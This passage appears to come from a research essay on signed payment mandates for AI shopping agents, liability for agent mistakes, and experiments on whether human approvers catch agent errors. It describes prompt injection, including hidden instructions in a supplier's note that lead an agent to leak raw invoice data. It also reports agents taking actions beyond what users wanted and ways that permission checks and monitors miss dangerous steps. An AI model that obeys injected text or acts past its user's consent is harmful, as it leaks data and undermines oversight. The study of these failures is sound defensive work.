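Version 0.1 of AP2 illustrates the process with a user who wants two tickets to a July concert in Las Vegas. She wants them as soon as sales open, for at most $1,000 and as close to the main stage as possible.

1. Request: the user tells the agent this in ordinary words.
2. Restatement: the agent repeats back what it takes her to want. AP2 calls this text the "prompt playback".
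3. Signature: she approves the restatement and proves her identity, for example with a fingerprint. Her device then signs an "intent mandate", which contains the playback and can also list the products, the payment methods and an expiry time.
4. Merchant's check: the merchant reads the mandate and decides whether it can fill the order. In the example it finds three kinds of seat that fit, and asks to show her the options.
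5. Final approval: the agent calls her back. She picks one option and signs a "cart mandate" with the exact tickets and price.
6. Payment: the merchant or its payment company sends the charge to the card network and the bank, which also learn that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

The merchant may skip the fifth step. According to AP2, it could instead fill the order with the cheapest tickets that meet the criteria, which would probably disappoint this user. "At most $1,000" is a limit, so every pair of tickets either passes or fails. "As close as possible" is a preference, which ranks the pairs that pass. If p(t) is the price of a pair t and d(t) is its distance from the stage, she wants:

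the t with the smallest d(t) among all t with p(t) ≤ $1,000

A merchant that checks only the price will accept any pair in that group, including two seats at the back for $200. The merchant also has its own interest in the answer, since under AP2 it is expected to weigh the sales it might lose by interrupting a user against the cost of returns and unhappy customers.

### Version 0.2 and its machine-checked limits

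AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current version, replaces the intent and cart mandates with a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate contains limits that the user signs before leaving the agent to work, and a closed mandate authorises one specific purchase. If the user is present, she signs the closed mandates herself. If she is absent, the agent signs them with its own key, and the merchant must check the purchase against every limit in her open checkout mandate.

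The merchant has to run this check in ordinary deterministic code, without a language model, because AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model in the system as a possible attacker. It assumes that nobody can prevent prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page, for instance, manipulates an agent.

For the same reason, the user must approve mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may control. An agent therefore can't draft a mandate for $1,000 and describe it to her as one for $100. This removes one danger in the contractor example, where the tool might have generated its summary from the manager's sentence instead of the rule. But the screen shows only what the mandate contains, so if the agent left out one of her wishes, the screen will omit it too.

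The concert request would probably lose some of its detail in this way. Version 0.2 defines limits on products, merchants, amounts, payment methods and dates, but not on distance from a stage. The product limit is also a list of acceptable product codes, and tickets that are not yet on sale may not have codes.

Developers can add new kinds of limit if they supply a method for checking them. A limit such as "in the first ten rows" would be easy to check. To check "as close as possible", the merchant would have to compare the chosen seats with all the others available. A merchant that doesn't recognise a limit must treat it as failed, and can then bring the user back to approve the purchase herself. This default is sensible, but it protects the user only if the agent wrote the limit into the mandate.

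In version 0.1, the signed playback would have kept the words "close to the main stage", so a person could later compare them with the seats. Version 0.2 still requires the agent to repeat the request back, but none of the limits it defines would preserve those words. Software can check the new record more reliably, but the record may contain less of what the user asked for. Verifiable Intent could make up for some of this loss, since Fourez says it captures the consumer's specific instructions.

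Developers can make mistakes even with the limits that software can check. The documentation defines the maximum payment in whole cents, so a limit of $1,000 is written as 100,000. But the short example under that definition has a maximum of 100.50, which is not a whole number of cents, and the example for a separate budget field has 1000.00, apparently in dollars. A developer who confused the two conventions would make a unit error similar to the one at UCSF and set a limit 100 times too high or too low.

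Version 0.2 explicitly excludes from its scope how the agent works out what the user wants before assembling a mandate. This is its largest omission, though a payment standard can reasonably leave interpretation to the companies that build agents. As a result, nothing is signed until after the step in which the agent might turn "red shoes" into "blue shoes".

### What each signature proves

A digital signature ties a record to a secret key and lets anyone check that the record has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. AP2 uses several signatures, and each is evidence of something different.

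| Signature | What it proves | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| The merchant's, on the checkout | The merchant offered these goods at this price | That the goods suit the user |
| The user's, on an open mandate | Someone who could use the signing key approved these limits | That the limits match her request, or that she read them |
| The agent's, on a closed mandate | The agent she authorised chose this purchase | That the choice was good, or that nobody had manipulated the agent |
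| The user's, on a closed mandate | Someone who could use the signing key approved this exact purchase | That she noticed any difference from her request |

AP2 lets the company behind the agent provide the user's signature with the company's own key, after showing her the mandate on its own trusted surface and collecting her consent. The signature then proves only that the company's system recorded her consent. If she denies consenting, the main evidence against her comes from the company whose agent she is complaining about.

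AP2 requires such a company to prevent the agent from accessing the signing key. That protects the user from a rogue agent, but not from a fault in the company's approval screen. AP2 also allows a credential from an independent issuer, such as the user's bank, which would be better evidence.

### Approved and unapproved wrong purchases

Version 0.1 includes a table of common disputes and the evidence relevant to each. Two rows cover a "mispick", in which the agent chooses the wrong item.

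In one case, the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the final cart. The key evidence is the cart mandate, which lists the blue shoes and carries her signature. In the other, the agent buys something without showing her the cart, and the purchase violates her signed intent mandate, for example by exceeding the budget. The key evidence is the discrepancy between the intent mandate and the purchase.

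A signed cart is strong evidence in a dispute between the user and the merchant, because the merchant sold exactly what she approved. It is much weaker evidence in a dispute between the user and the company behind the agent, because she asked that company's product for red shoes and it offered her blue ones. The table does not distinguish between these two disputes.

Version 0.2 makes the second dispute harder for the user to win. In version 0.1's sample transaction, she is present throughout but still confirms an intent mandate before the agent starts to shop, so the records could show both a request for red shoes and a cart with blue ones. In version 0.2, a user who is present signs only the final checkout and payment. The company's chat logs may still contain her original request, but no signed record has to.

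A signed cart also doesn't distinguish a user who overlooked the word "blue" from one who is lying about it, because both leave the same record. Another row of the table covers a person who buys something and later falsely claims fraud to get a refund, and the key evidence is again a mandate with the user's signature.

No row in the table covers a purchase that obeys the mandate but not the user's wishes. Suppose the agent spends $200 on two seats at the back while better ones are available for $900. The user never saw the seats, so this is not an approved mispick. If her mandate contains only the event, the merchant and the $1,000 limit, there is no discrepancy between it and the purchase either. If a version 0.1 playback mentioned seats close to the stage, she could cite it, though a merchant could reply that "close" is vague.

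Such cases will probably make up a larger share of disputes under version 0.2, because the checks should stop most purchases that break a written limit. The checks can miss double purchases, however. An agent might use the same open mandate to buy two pairs of tickets at $900 each, and each payment would pass the $1,000 test. AP2 forbids agents to do this, but says payment companies "may" rather than "must" reject overlapping purchases. This safeguard is surprisingly weak, given that AP2's designers regard the agent as a possible attacker.

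Version 0.1 presents the dispute table as an outline of how liability could be allocated, but the table lists only the evidence, not who should bear the loss for any of these purchases. Version 0.1 also calls the table "not a binding contract of any kind", since each payment network will write its own rules. A network could accept a signed cart as genuine and still require the merchant to take back the blue shoes.

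One of version 0.1's principles is that accountability should usually fall on a real-world entity, "user, merchant or issuer" (the issuer is the bank that issued the card), and on the AI agent only if an important decision it made was wrong. But a program cannot pay anyone, so holding the agent accountable would have to mean holding the company that made or ran it accountable. The principle does not list that company, although version 0.1 elsewhere raises the question of whether the agent's developer should be accountable. Version 0.2 leaves the details of dispute resolution out of scope.

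### The objection to "verified" intent

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that nobody can verify intent. They distinguish between checking whether an agent's action follows rules, such as a budget or a list of permitted merchants, and checking whether the action is what the user wanted. Software can answer the first question with a yes or no, and can confirm the answer afterwards. They say the answer to the second can only ever be an estimate, because intent has no formal definition and nobody can observe another person's state of mind. A user's later feedback is weak evidence of intent, since it partly reflects how the purchase turned out and what she is willing to put up with.

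They concede that the cryptography of Verifiable Intent is sound. It binds the amount, the merchant and the time window, and it carries the user's open-ended instructions with no claim that it enforces them. They object to the name, which could lead auditors, regulators and users to believe that the harder problem is solved.

The designers' best reply is that a signed record proves what the user authorised, and that this is all a payment system needs. Mastercard claims only that Verifiable Intent provides evidence that an agent stayed within the scope a human delegated to it. That claim is defensible because a court can find that someone signed a $1,000 limit without establishing what they were thinking, and the signed record is far better evidence than a company's private log.

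However, the designers don't always keep to it. AP2's documentation presents proof of intent, such as a signed mandate, as protection against an agent "hallucinating" an incorrect purchase. Version 0.2 also states that the limits in a mandate let a merchant verify that a purchase matches the user's intent. The two $200 seats at the back would pass that test, so "verifiable authorisation" would be a more accurate name.

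Bhatia and Neuman's claim is too strong for simple purchases. A person who asked for red shoes and received blue ones knows that the agent got it wrong, and most observers would believe her. As with other formalisations, only the user can make the final comparison with what she intended, but she can often do so easily. Their claim is more convincing for the concert tickets, because she may never have decided how much extra she would pay to sit ten rows closer.

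They recommend that systems report the rule check as pass or fail and, separately, an estimate of how well the action matches the user's intent. The confidence a system needs before it acts should depend mainly on whether the action is reversible. An agent could then buy returnable shoes on a fairly uncertain reading of a request, but would have to ask the user before buying non-refundable tickets. Version 0.1 would support this quite well, because its mandates can include refund conditions.

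Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that designers could tune the estimate only against the same unreliable feedback, and that a system that asked too often would cause approval fatigue.

Bhatia and Neuman's main example shows a loss that no mandate would prevent. A user lets an agent pay a holding deposit on a flat and send the documents the application requires. The agent pays, and then the letting agency's agent demands her complete bank history and biometric identification. Security software stops the process, and she loses the deposit. The payment was authorised and the software was right to stop the process, but she would have been better off if the agent had never started. A person in her place could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman suggest that a permission should include the step that undoes its effects if the task fails.

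### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, limit a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers when she pays by debit card or bank transfer. Regulation E defines an unauthorised transfer as one that another person starts without actual authority and from which the consumer gets no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave a card or other means of access, until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, a consumer who gives a relative or colleague such access is fully liable for what they spend, even if they exceed the authority she gave them.

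These rules concern persons, and a program is not a person. If the law treats the agent as the user's tool, she made the transfer herself. If it treats the company behind the agent as the person who made the transfer, she has usually given that company access to her account. In both cases her purchase of bad seats looks authorised. If a thief takes over her account and gives the agent orders, the result is different because she gave the thief no access. Her bank would have to bear most or all of the loss if she reported it promptly.

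A user has a better argument when the agent breaks a limit she signed. A bank cannot know what spending limit she gave her cousin, which is one reason for making her bear the loss when the cousin exceeds it. Under AP2, however, the payment mandate contains the limit, and the company that supplies her payment details must check it before releasing them. If a charge of $1,200 goes through against a mandate for $1,000, that company has failed to make a required check.

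It is unclear whether courts or regulators will accept such arguments. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, says that existing protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability*, a note on a law firm's website, that purchases made by AI could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. In June 2026 Representative Bill Foster questioned whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

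Credit card rules are similar but protect the cardholder somewhat more. Regulation Z caps her liability for unauthorised use at $50, but use by someone with "actual, implied, or apparent authority" does not count as unauthorised. Roughly, a buyer has apparent authority when the cardholder's own conduct gives the seller good reason to believe that the buyer may act for her. A signed mandate is excellent evidence that the agent has authority up to the mandate's limit, and it shows the merchant that the agent has none above it.

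A credit card holder can also dispute a charge for goods she did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. This covers a merchant who takes the money and ships nothing. It helps much less if the merchant ships the blue shoes the agent ordered, since those are the goods the two sides agreed on.

Many card disputes end in a chargeback. The cardholder's bank reverses the payment under the card network's rules, and the merchant can contest the reversal. Version 0.1 allows merchants to submit signed mandates as evidence at that stage. The mandates help the user if the purchase broke her limits, and help the merchant if she signed the cart or if the purchase stayed within limits that the agent wrote badly.

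EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, has published a draft framework for card payments by agents. It would let merchants, banks and card networks see evidence of what the consumer authorised, which they do not routinely exchange now, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

American Express has gone further and promised to absorb some losses. In April 2026 it announced that, "in the future", it would protect eligible customers from charges related to AI agent error. The protection will apply only if the cardholder has authorised the agent and the agent has sent American Express the customer's authenticated purchase intent. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* adds that the agent must be registered and that a list of registered agents is coming soon.

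An American Express executive told This Week in Fintech that the company would log the intent it receives, such as an instruction to buy a flight if the fare drops below a set price. If the agent then paid more than that, the error would be easy to prove. A misunderstanding would be harder to prove, because the agent itself sends the record of what the customer wanted. If the agent misunderstood her and she approved its version without noticing, the purchase will match the intent on file. The promise would therefore cover that purchase only if "agent error" includes mistakes made before the customer approved the record.

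Still, it makes sense for the card issuer to bear the loss. Unlike an individual user, the issuer can spread the cost of occasional mistakes over many customers, and could refuse to register agents that make too many mistakes.

A bill in the US Senate would make agents easier to use without settling who pays for their mistakes. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which would require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to let people use outside agents of their choice (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Let Consumers Bring Their Own AI Agents*). DLA Piper's *Senator Warner’s discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026) noted on 1 July that Warner had not yet formally introduced it. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), referred to it in July by a Senate bill number, S. 5051, which suggests that he has since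 done so.

Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and agent providers when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm describes a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than she expected. If she had signed a mandate with no price limit, every signature on the booking would be valid.

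## Experiments on whether approvers catch errors they are shown

The user in the hotel example would have had to notice the missing price limit before she signed the mandate. Researchers have begun to measure how often people notice mistakes in what they approve. One of the largest experiments comes from Anthropic, an AI company that makes Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, users had to approve these commands one at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) announced that an automated check would take over most of these approvals, and presented the experiment as a reason for the change.

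### One dangerous command among routine ones

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was different, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

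Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. If the testers' refusals had been independent of auto mode's, they would have stopped about 16. The numbers are small, but the two checks seem to have tended to fail on the same cases, as the successive checks at UCSF did. Asking a person to approve everything that auto mode allowed would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

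Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. But fatigue cannot be the main reason for the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Part of the decline may come from differences between testers, since someone who approves everything quickly will reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than someone who reads each one.

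Anthropic sells the product that did well in this comparison, and it published the result to support a decision about that product. The testers were also not working on their own code. A developer would presumably look harder if their own database were at stake, while a tester might reasonably think that a destructive command in a throwaway environment hurts nobody. But people who know they are being evaluated also tend to be more careful. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how developers behave at work, though only a very large correction would make manual approval look reliable.

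Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

The 89% also depends on the commands being clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses the company examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as having the user's consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code) has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the shared history. Anthropic says auto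 mode is no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Outside the experiment, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, while conceding that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. The concession matters more than it may seem. Let d be the share of prompts that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous prompts that a user refuses, and f the share of harmless prompts that she refuses. Then:

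approval rate = 1 − d × c − (1 − d) × f

When dangerous commands are rare, the approval rate is almost no guide to whether users would notice one. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who refuses every dangerous command and 2.9% of the harmless ones approves 97% of prompts, and so does a user who approves every dangerous command and refuses 3% of the harmless ones.

The figure for plans is more informative, because users reject 39% of the plans of work that Claude presents for approval, which shows that the same people do object to some requests. A plan contains many choices, so there is more to disagree with, and a user may also reject one because it has helped her see what she wants. In either case, she must have read at least some of it.

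Users' settings are clearer evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. Another 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

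Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied their oversight with the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. The study warns tool makers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a preference for the action. A tool that learns from a user's clicks could mistake that fatigue for standing permission. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of oversight that began with 12 people's everyday use of AI, participants could describe occasions when they had checked less, but had not necessarily noticed at the time.

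### Errors in simulated flights

Psychologists described this pattern decades before coding agents existed. In an experiment that Skitka reported to NASA, 80 students flew simulated flights, and half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail, but said that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average.

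Overall, though, the students with the aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. Relying on the aid was sensible most of the time, which is one reason it is hard to train people out of it.

A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no effect, nor did adding a second crew member. Telling students they must verify every recommendation did not significantly help. Teaching them about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on errors of omission. This is discouraging for missing conditions such as the folder rule's end date, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look for them.

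### Which kinds of accountability help

In the first of these experiments, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both omission and commission. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether making people accountable would reduce these errors. People made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. A bank or hospital that judges staff by how quickly they clear a queue of approvals doesn't hold them accountable for either.

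Other experiments are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had earlier found that making professional pilots accountable in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but this correlation may simply mean that careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* found that, in a simulated combat task with 52 students, a less reliable aid led to more identification errors, but not among students whom the experimenters had made accountable.

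Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly after reading that it could make errors, but not after reading that they were responsible for the decision. Those who checked more thoroughly tended to choose better applicants.

These results may differ because "accountable" meant different things to the participants. Someone who expects to defend her accuracy before what Bovens calls a forum has a reason to prepare for questions, whereas an on-screen sentence about responsibility gives her nothing new to do. A warning that the system makes errors tells her what to look for. A line such as "you are responsible for reviewing this output" may help a company in a later dispute, but Kupfer and colleagues give little reason to think it makes anyone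 read more closely.

### People reading formal specifications

In the flight simulator, the correct information was on a gauge that anyone could read, but someone approving a formal artefact may see the correct text and still misunderstand it.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people catch errors in specifications written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when. They first reviewed 25 papers that claimed people could interpret such specifications, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors. They then showed 62 participants a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's robots. Participants had to judge whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that met it would win the game for blue, whether it allowed plans in which blue lost, or whether no plan could satisfy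 it.

Average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was higher than the 33% expected from guessing evenly among three answers, but lower than the score of about 50% that a person would have got by answering "valid" every time, because half of the specifications were valid.

Participants tended to accept valid specifications correctly, but when a specification allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A manager would make the same mistake by checking the folder rule only against a contractor opening the folder on Thursday, a case the rule handles correctly.

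Participants who were more familiar with formal methods were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.279, where 1 is perfect), but scores varied widely among the 13 who knew the field well. Those 13 were also just as confident when wrong as when right. Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, although participants preferred the English version.

A follow-up with the same short title, *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to improve teaching with active learning, in which people work through problems instead of only reading about them. Accuracy averaged 65%, and the groups with active learning did not do significantly better than the group without it, even with feedback.

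Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 Python programmers on postconditions that language models had written for short functions. A postcondition counted as correct if it never rejected a right output. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. Neither years of experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy.

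The gap was largest for the function that finds the elements two lists have in common, the same task on which expert reviewers had overlooked an omission in GPT-4's specification. The incorrect postcondition kept duplicates from the first list. For the lists [1,1,2] and [1,4], the right output is [1], but the postcondition requires [1,1]. Only 10% of the programmers shown this postcondition noticed the fault, while 92% of those shown the correct version accepted it.

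These faulty postconditions rejected something they should have allowed. For access and payments, a rule that allows too much is more worrying. Kaufman and Murali also asked the programmers how fully each postcondition captured the function's behaviour. For the correct postconditions, the answers had a correlation of only 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs each would catch. The programmers could tell to some extent which specifications left things out, but not reliably.

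Some of the postconditions in this experiment came with a plain-language comment, which was the most direct test of translation transparency. Comments brought no overall improvement, even when they were exact. When a comment left out one of the postcondition's conditions, accuracy was significantly lower than with an exact comment (the odds of a correct judgement fell by about 42%), yet the programmers were more confident than when they had no comment. A tool that drops a detail when it paraphrases a rule may therefore make an approver more confident while leaving them less well informed.

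### Explanations and visible reasoning

Agents that browse the web or write code usually display a record of their steps, often with a summary, so that users can see how they reached a result. This record may not help even when it is accurate. When it is wrong, users may believe it over what is on the screen. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people used a web-browsing agent for tasks that included ordering a pizza. One participant also asked for two side dishes. The log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, although the browser showed only two.

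Participants did worse on harder tasks. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, participants and the agent together got the answer wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. Participants found the records long and repetitive, and missed small errors that changed the result.

The researchers then tried three shorter displays with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display built around the task's requirements. People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying that the agent's process had been reasonable. This mistake is easy to make because a sensible plan can include a badly executed step that a summary of the plan will not reveal.

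The final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. A third group of 12 found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were also more confident in the agent than people who used the original display. With only 12 people per study, a modest gain in accuracy could have gone undetected. The rise in misplaced confidence is harder to dismiss because it matches what Kaufman and Murali found with incomplete comments.

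*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface for questions about academic literature that shows each claim in an AI's answer beside the evidence for it. Participants said they trusted the AI less with this interface than with an ordinary one, but they relied on its answers about as much. Some participants edited little under time pressure, which may partly explain this. Many approvers also work under time pressure.

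In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered factual questions using ChatGPT, which explained its answers by default. Participants considered the explanations important for judging whether an answer was reliable, but when the answer was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it nine times and disagreeing four times. Inconsistencies made some of them hesitate, such as when ChatGPT dated Tesla's first car to 2008 and then to 2006.

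Explanations may still help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to argue that an explanation can increase overreliance unless it makes the conclusion easier to verify. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* adds that users need a real incentive to scrutinise the output. For example, a paragraph on why a payment is correct gives the approver more to read but nothing to check, whereas showing the payee's name and address next to the invoice would let her find a discrepancy in seconds.

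### Displays that improve detection

In their experiment, Hossain and colleagues compare four ways of presenting the same requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

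Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's restrictions. Each volunteer used one display throughout.

| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
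| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the last display showed the user's words above a statement that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The user had to decide whether the two conflicted. Someone reading the full log could have worked out the same facts about the attachment by connecting two entries.

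Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. Compared with the full log, the adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The participants were unpaid, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. Where a violation depended on several intermediate steps, the last two displays did equally badly, and participants approved seven of 30 forbidden requests under each. Even so, a prompt that shows only a short description is clearly a bad choice.

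These participants also had an advantage over real approvers, since half of the requests were bad and every request was therefore worth reading. With the short description, they refused 45% of the forbidden requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison, but the rarity of dangerous commands probably explains part of the difference.

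Better displays also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, 50 approvals would take almost 28 minutes, twice as long as with the short description. Few people will spend that long every day on requests that are nearly always harmless, which is a strong reason to ask them less often. Current products make it difficult to ask less often. According to *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposals and five commercial agents found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and an automated review they cannot inspect.

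One way to ask for approval less often is to have each decision cover more work. A plan for an afternoon's work may replace dozens of commands, and the 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans. But nobody has shown that they catch dangerous steps inside a plan at a similar rate, and the flowchart experiment suggests that a neat overview can hide a bad step. Kupfer and colleagues likewise recommend giving decision makers less aggregated data. A broader request probably works best if it still names the few steps that the user could not undo, such as deleting a database or sending a file outside the company.

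The remaining improvement is to make each check easier. In Kaufman and Murali's study, ten further programmers thought aloud as they judged postconditions. They usually used a counterexample when they rejected one, but in most of those cases they already suspected that something was wrong. They often didn't look for a counterexample when a specification looked right, so if a tool supplies one, the reader doesn't have to be suspicious first. TiCoder's questions about concrete inputs work this way. Siu and colleagues similarly propose showing example runs beside a specification. They also propose asking people which of several specifications is right instead of whether a particular one is, since people are inclined to answer yes.

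## Coding agents: what the contracts demand and what an approval records

People miss many of the errors in work they approve, yet the contracts for coding agents assume that the user checks everything. Farrag and Saber looked for anything in the agents' workflow that would show this check took place. In August 2026 they archived 121 items: documentation for four agents (GitHub's Copilot, Cognition's Devin, Anthropic's Claude Code and Anysphere's Cursor), the controls on GitHub's code-sharing platform, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. Cursor became Grok Build at the end of November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), but its contracts still come from Anysphere.

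### One change from request to release

Suppose a developer asks Copilot to "hide closed accounts from the customer list", and the agent writes code that also hides suspended accounts. The change is a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. The table shows what happens to it at each of Farrag and Saber's nine events, as GitHub documented them in August.

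| Event | Who may act, or goes on record as acting | Who must check | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the task | A developer with write access | Nobody | The assignment |
| Planning | Copilot | Nobody, though the developer can read the plan | The plan, in the session |
| Writing the code | Copilot as author, the developer as co-author | Nobody | A signed entry with a link to the session log |
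| Opening the pull request | Copilot | Nobody | The pull request |
| Running automated tests | A person with write access starts them | That person must click, unless the team turns this off | The log of the run |
| Review | A reviewer | Nobody, though GitHub advises it | A comment, if the reviewer submits one |
| Approval | Someone other than Copilot and the developer | That person, if the team requires approvals | A submitted review |
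| Merge | A person | A person must merge Copilot's pull request | The merge |
| Deployment | Reviewers the team names | Those reviewers, if the team requires them | Their approval |

GitHub's terms for individuals make the user responsible for the output throughout, so a column for consequences would have the same entry in every row. No provider's terms connect that responsibility to a particular event, and none of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine events in its software sense. Where "assignment" appears, for example, it means the transfer of a contract or licence.

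Several checks in the table are weaker than they look. GitHub advises people to read the agent's code before they start the tests, but the button that starts them works even if they haven't. GitHub's app also has an "agent merge" option, which lets a user tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as the platform's rules allow.

If the team does not require approvals, the developer can merge the change without a second person looking at it. The suspended accounts then disappear from the list, even though everyone followed the procedure.

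### A record of approval and a record of checking

An approval in the log doesn't show what the approver examined or concluded, such as whether she opened the customer list and looked for a suspended account. Farrag and Saber found no page describing a record that would show this for any of the four agents at any of the nine events.

GitHub's audit log does not record a review's verdict, so an approval looks the same as a comment, and the log keeps these entries for only 180 days. The pull request's page shows who approved the change and normally outlasts the log, so Farrag and Saber go too far in concluding that, seven months after a merge, the published record could not show who had endorsed the change. Neither the log nor the page shows what the approver understood.

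Findings that something is undocumented are easily overturned. Farrag and Saber made eight more specific claims of this type, and later readers refuted five of them. The finding about records of checking held up when a second researcher read the vendors' pages, but there may be exceptions elsewhere. GitHub (2026) has since come slightly closer to keeping such a record by letting people give a reason when they resolve a comment from Copilot's automated reviewer.

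This gap existed before coding agents. Farrag and Saber cite research on three open-source projects, which found that components had more defects after release when their changes had received little review discussion. They also cite an inspection of 717 pull requests written by agents, in which 5.5% of the merged ones showed no visible interaction and 33.1% of the rejected ones had no observable reason for rejection. Someone may still have read those changes carefully without leaving a comment.

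A compulsory record of checking would probably soon become a formality if the question were "Have you reviewed this change?" A concrete question of the kind used in TiCoder, such as "Should a suspended account appear in this list?", would leave better evidence.

### Compulsory checks and human checks

For each check, Farrag and Saber ask separately whether the product can proceed without it and whether a person performs it. Governance frameworks often rank oversight on a single scale instead.

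| | A person checks | Software checks |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | A colleague's approval, if the team requires one | Tests that must pass before a merge; Cursor's approval agent |
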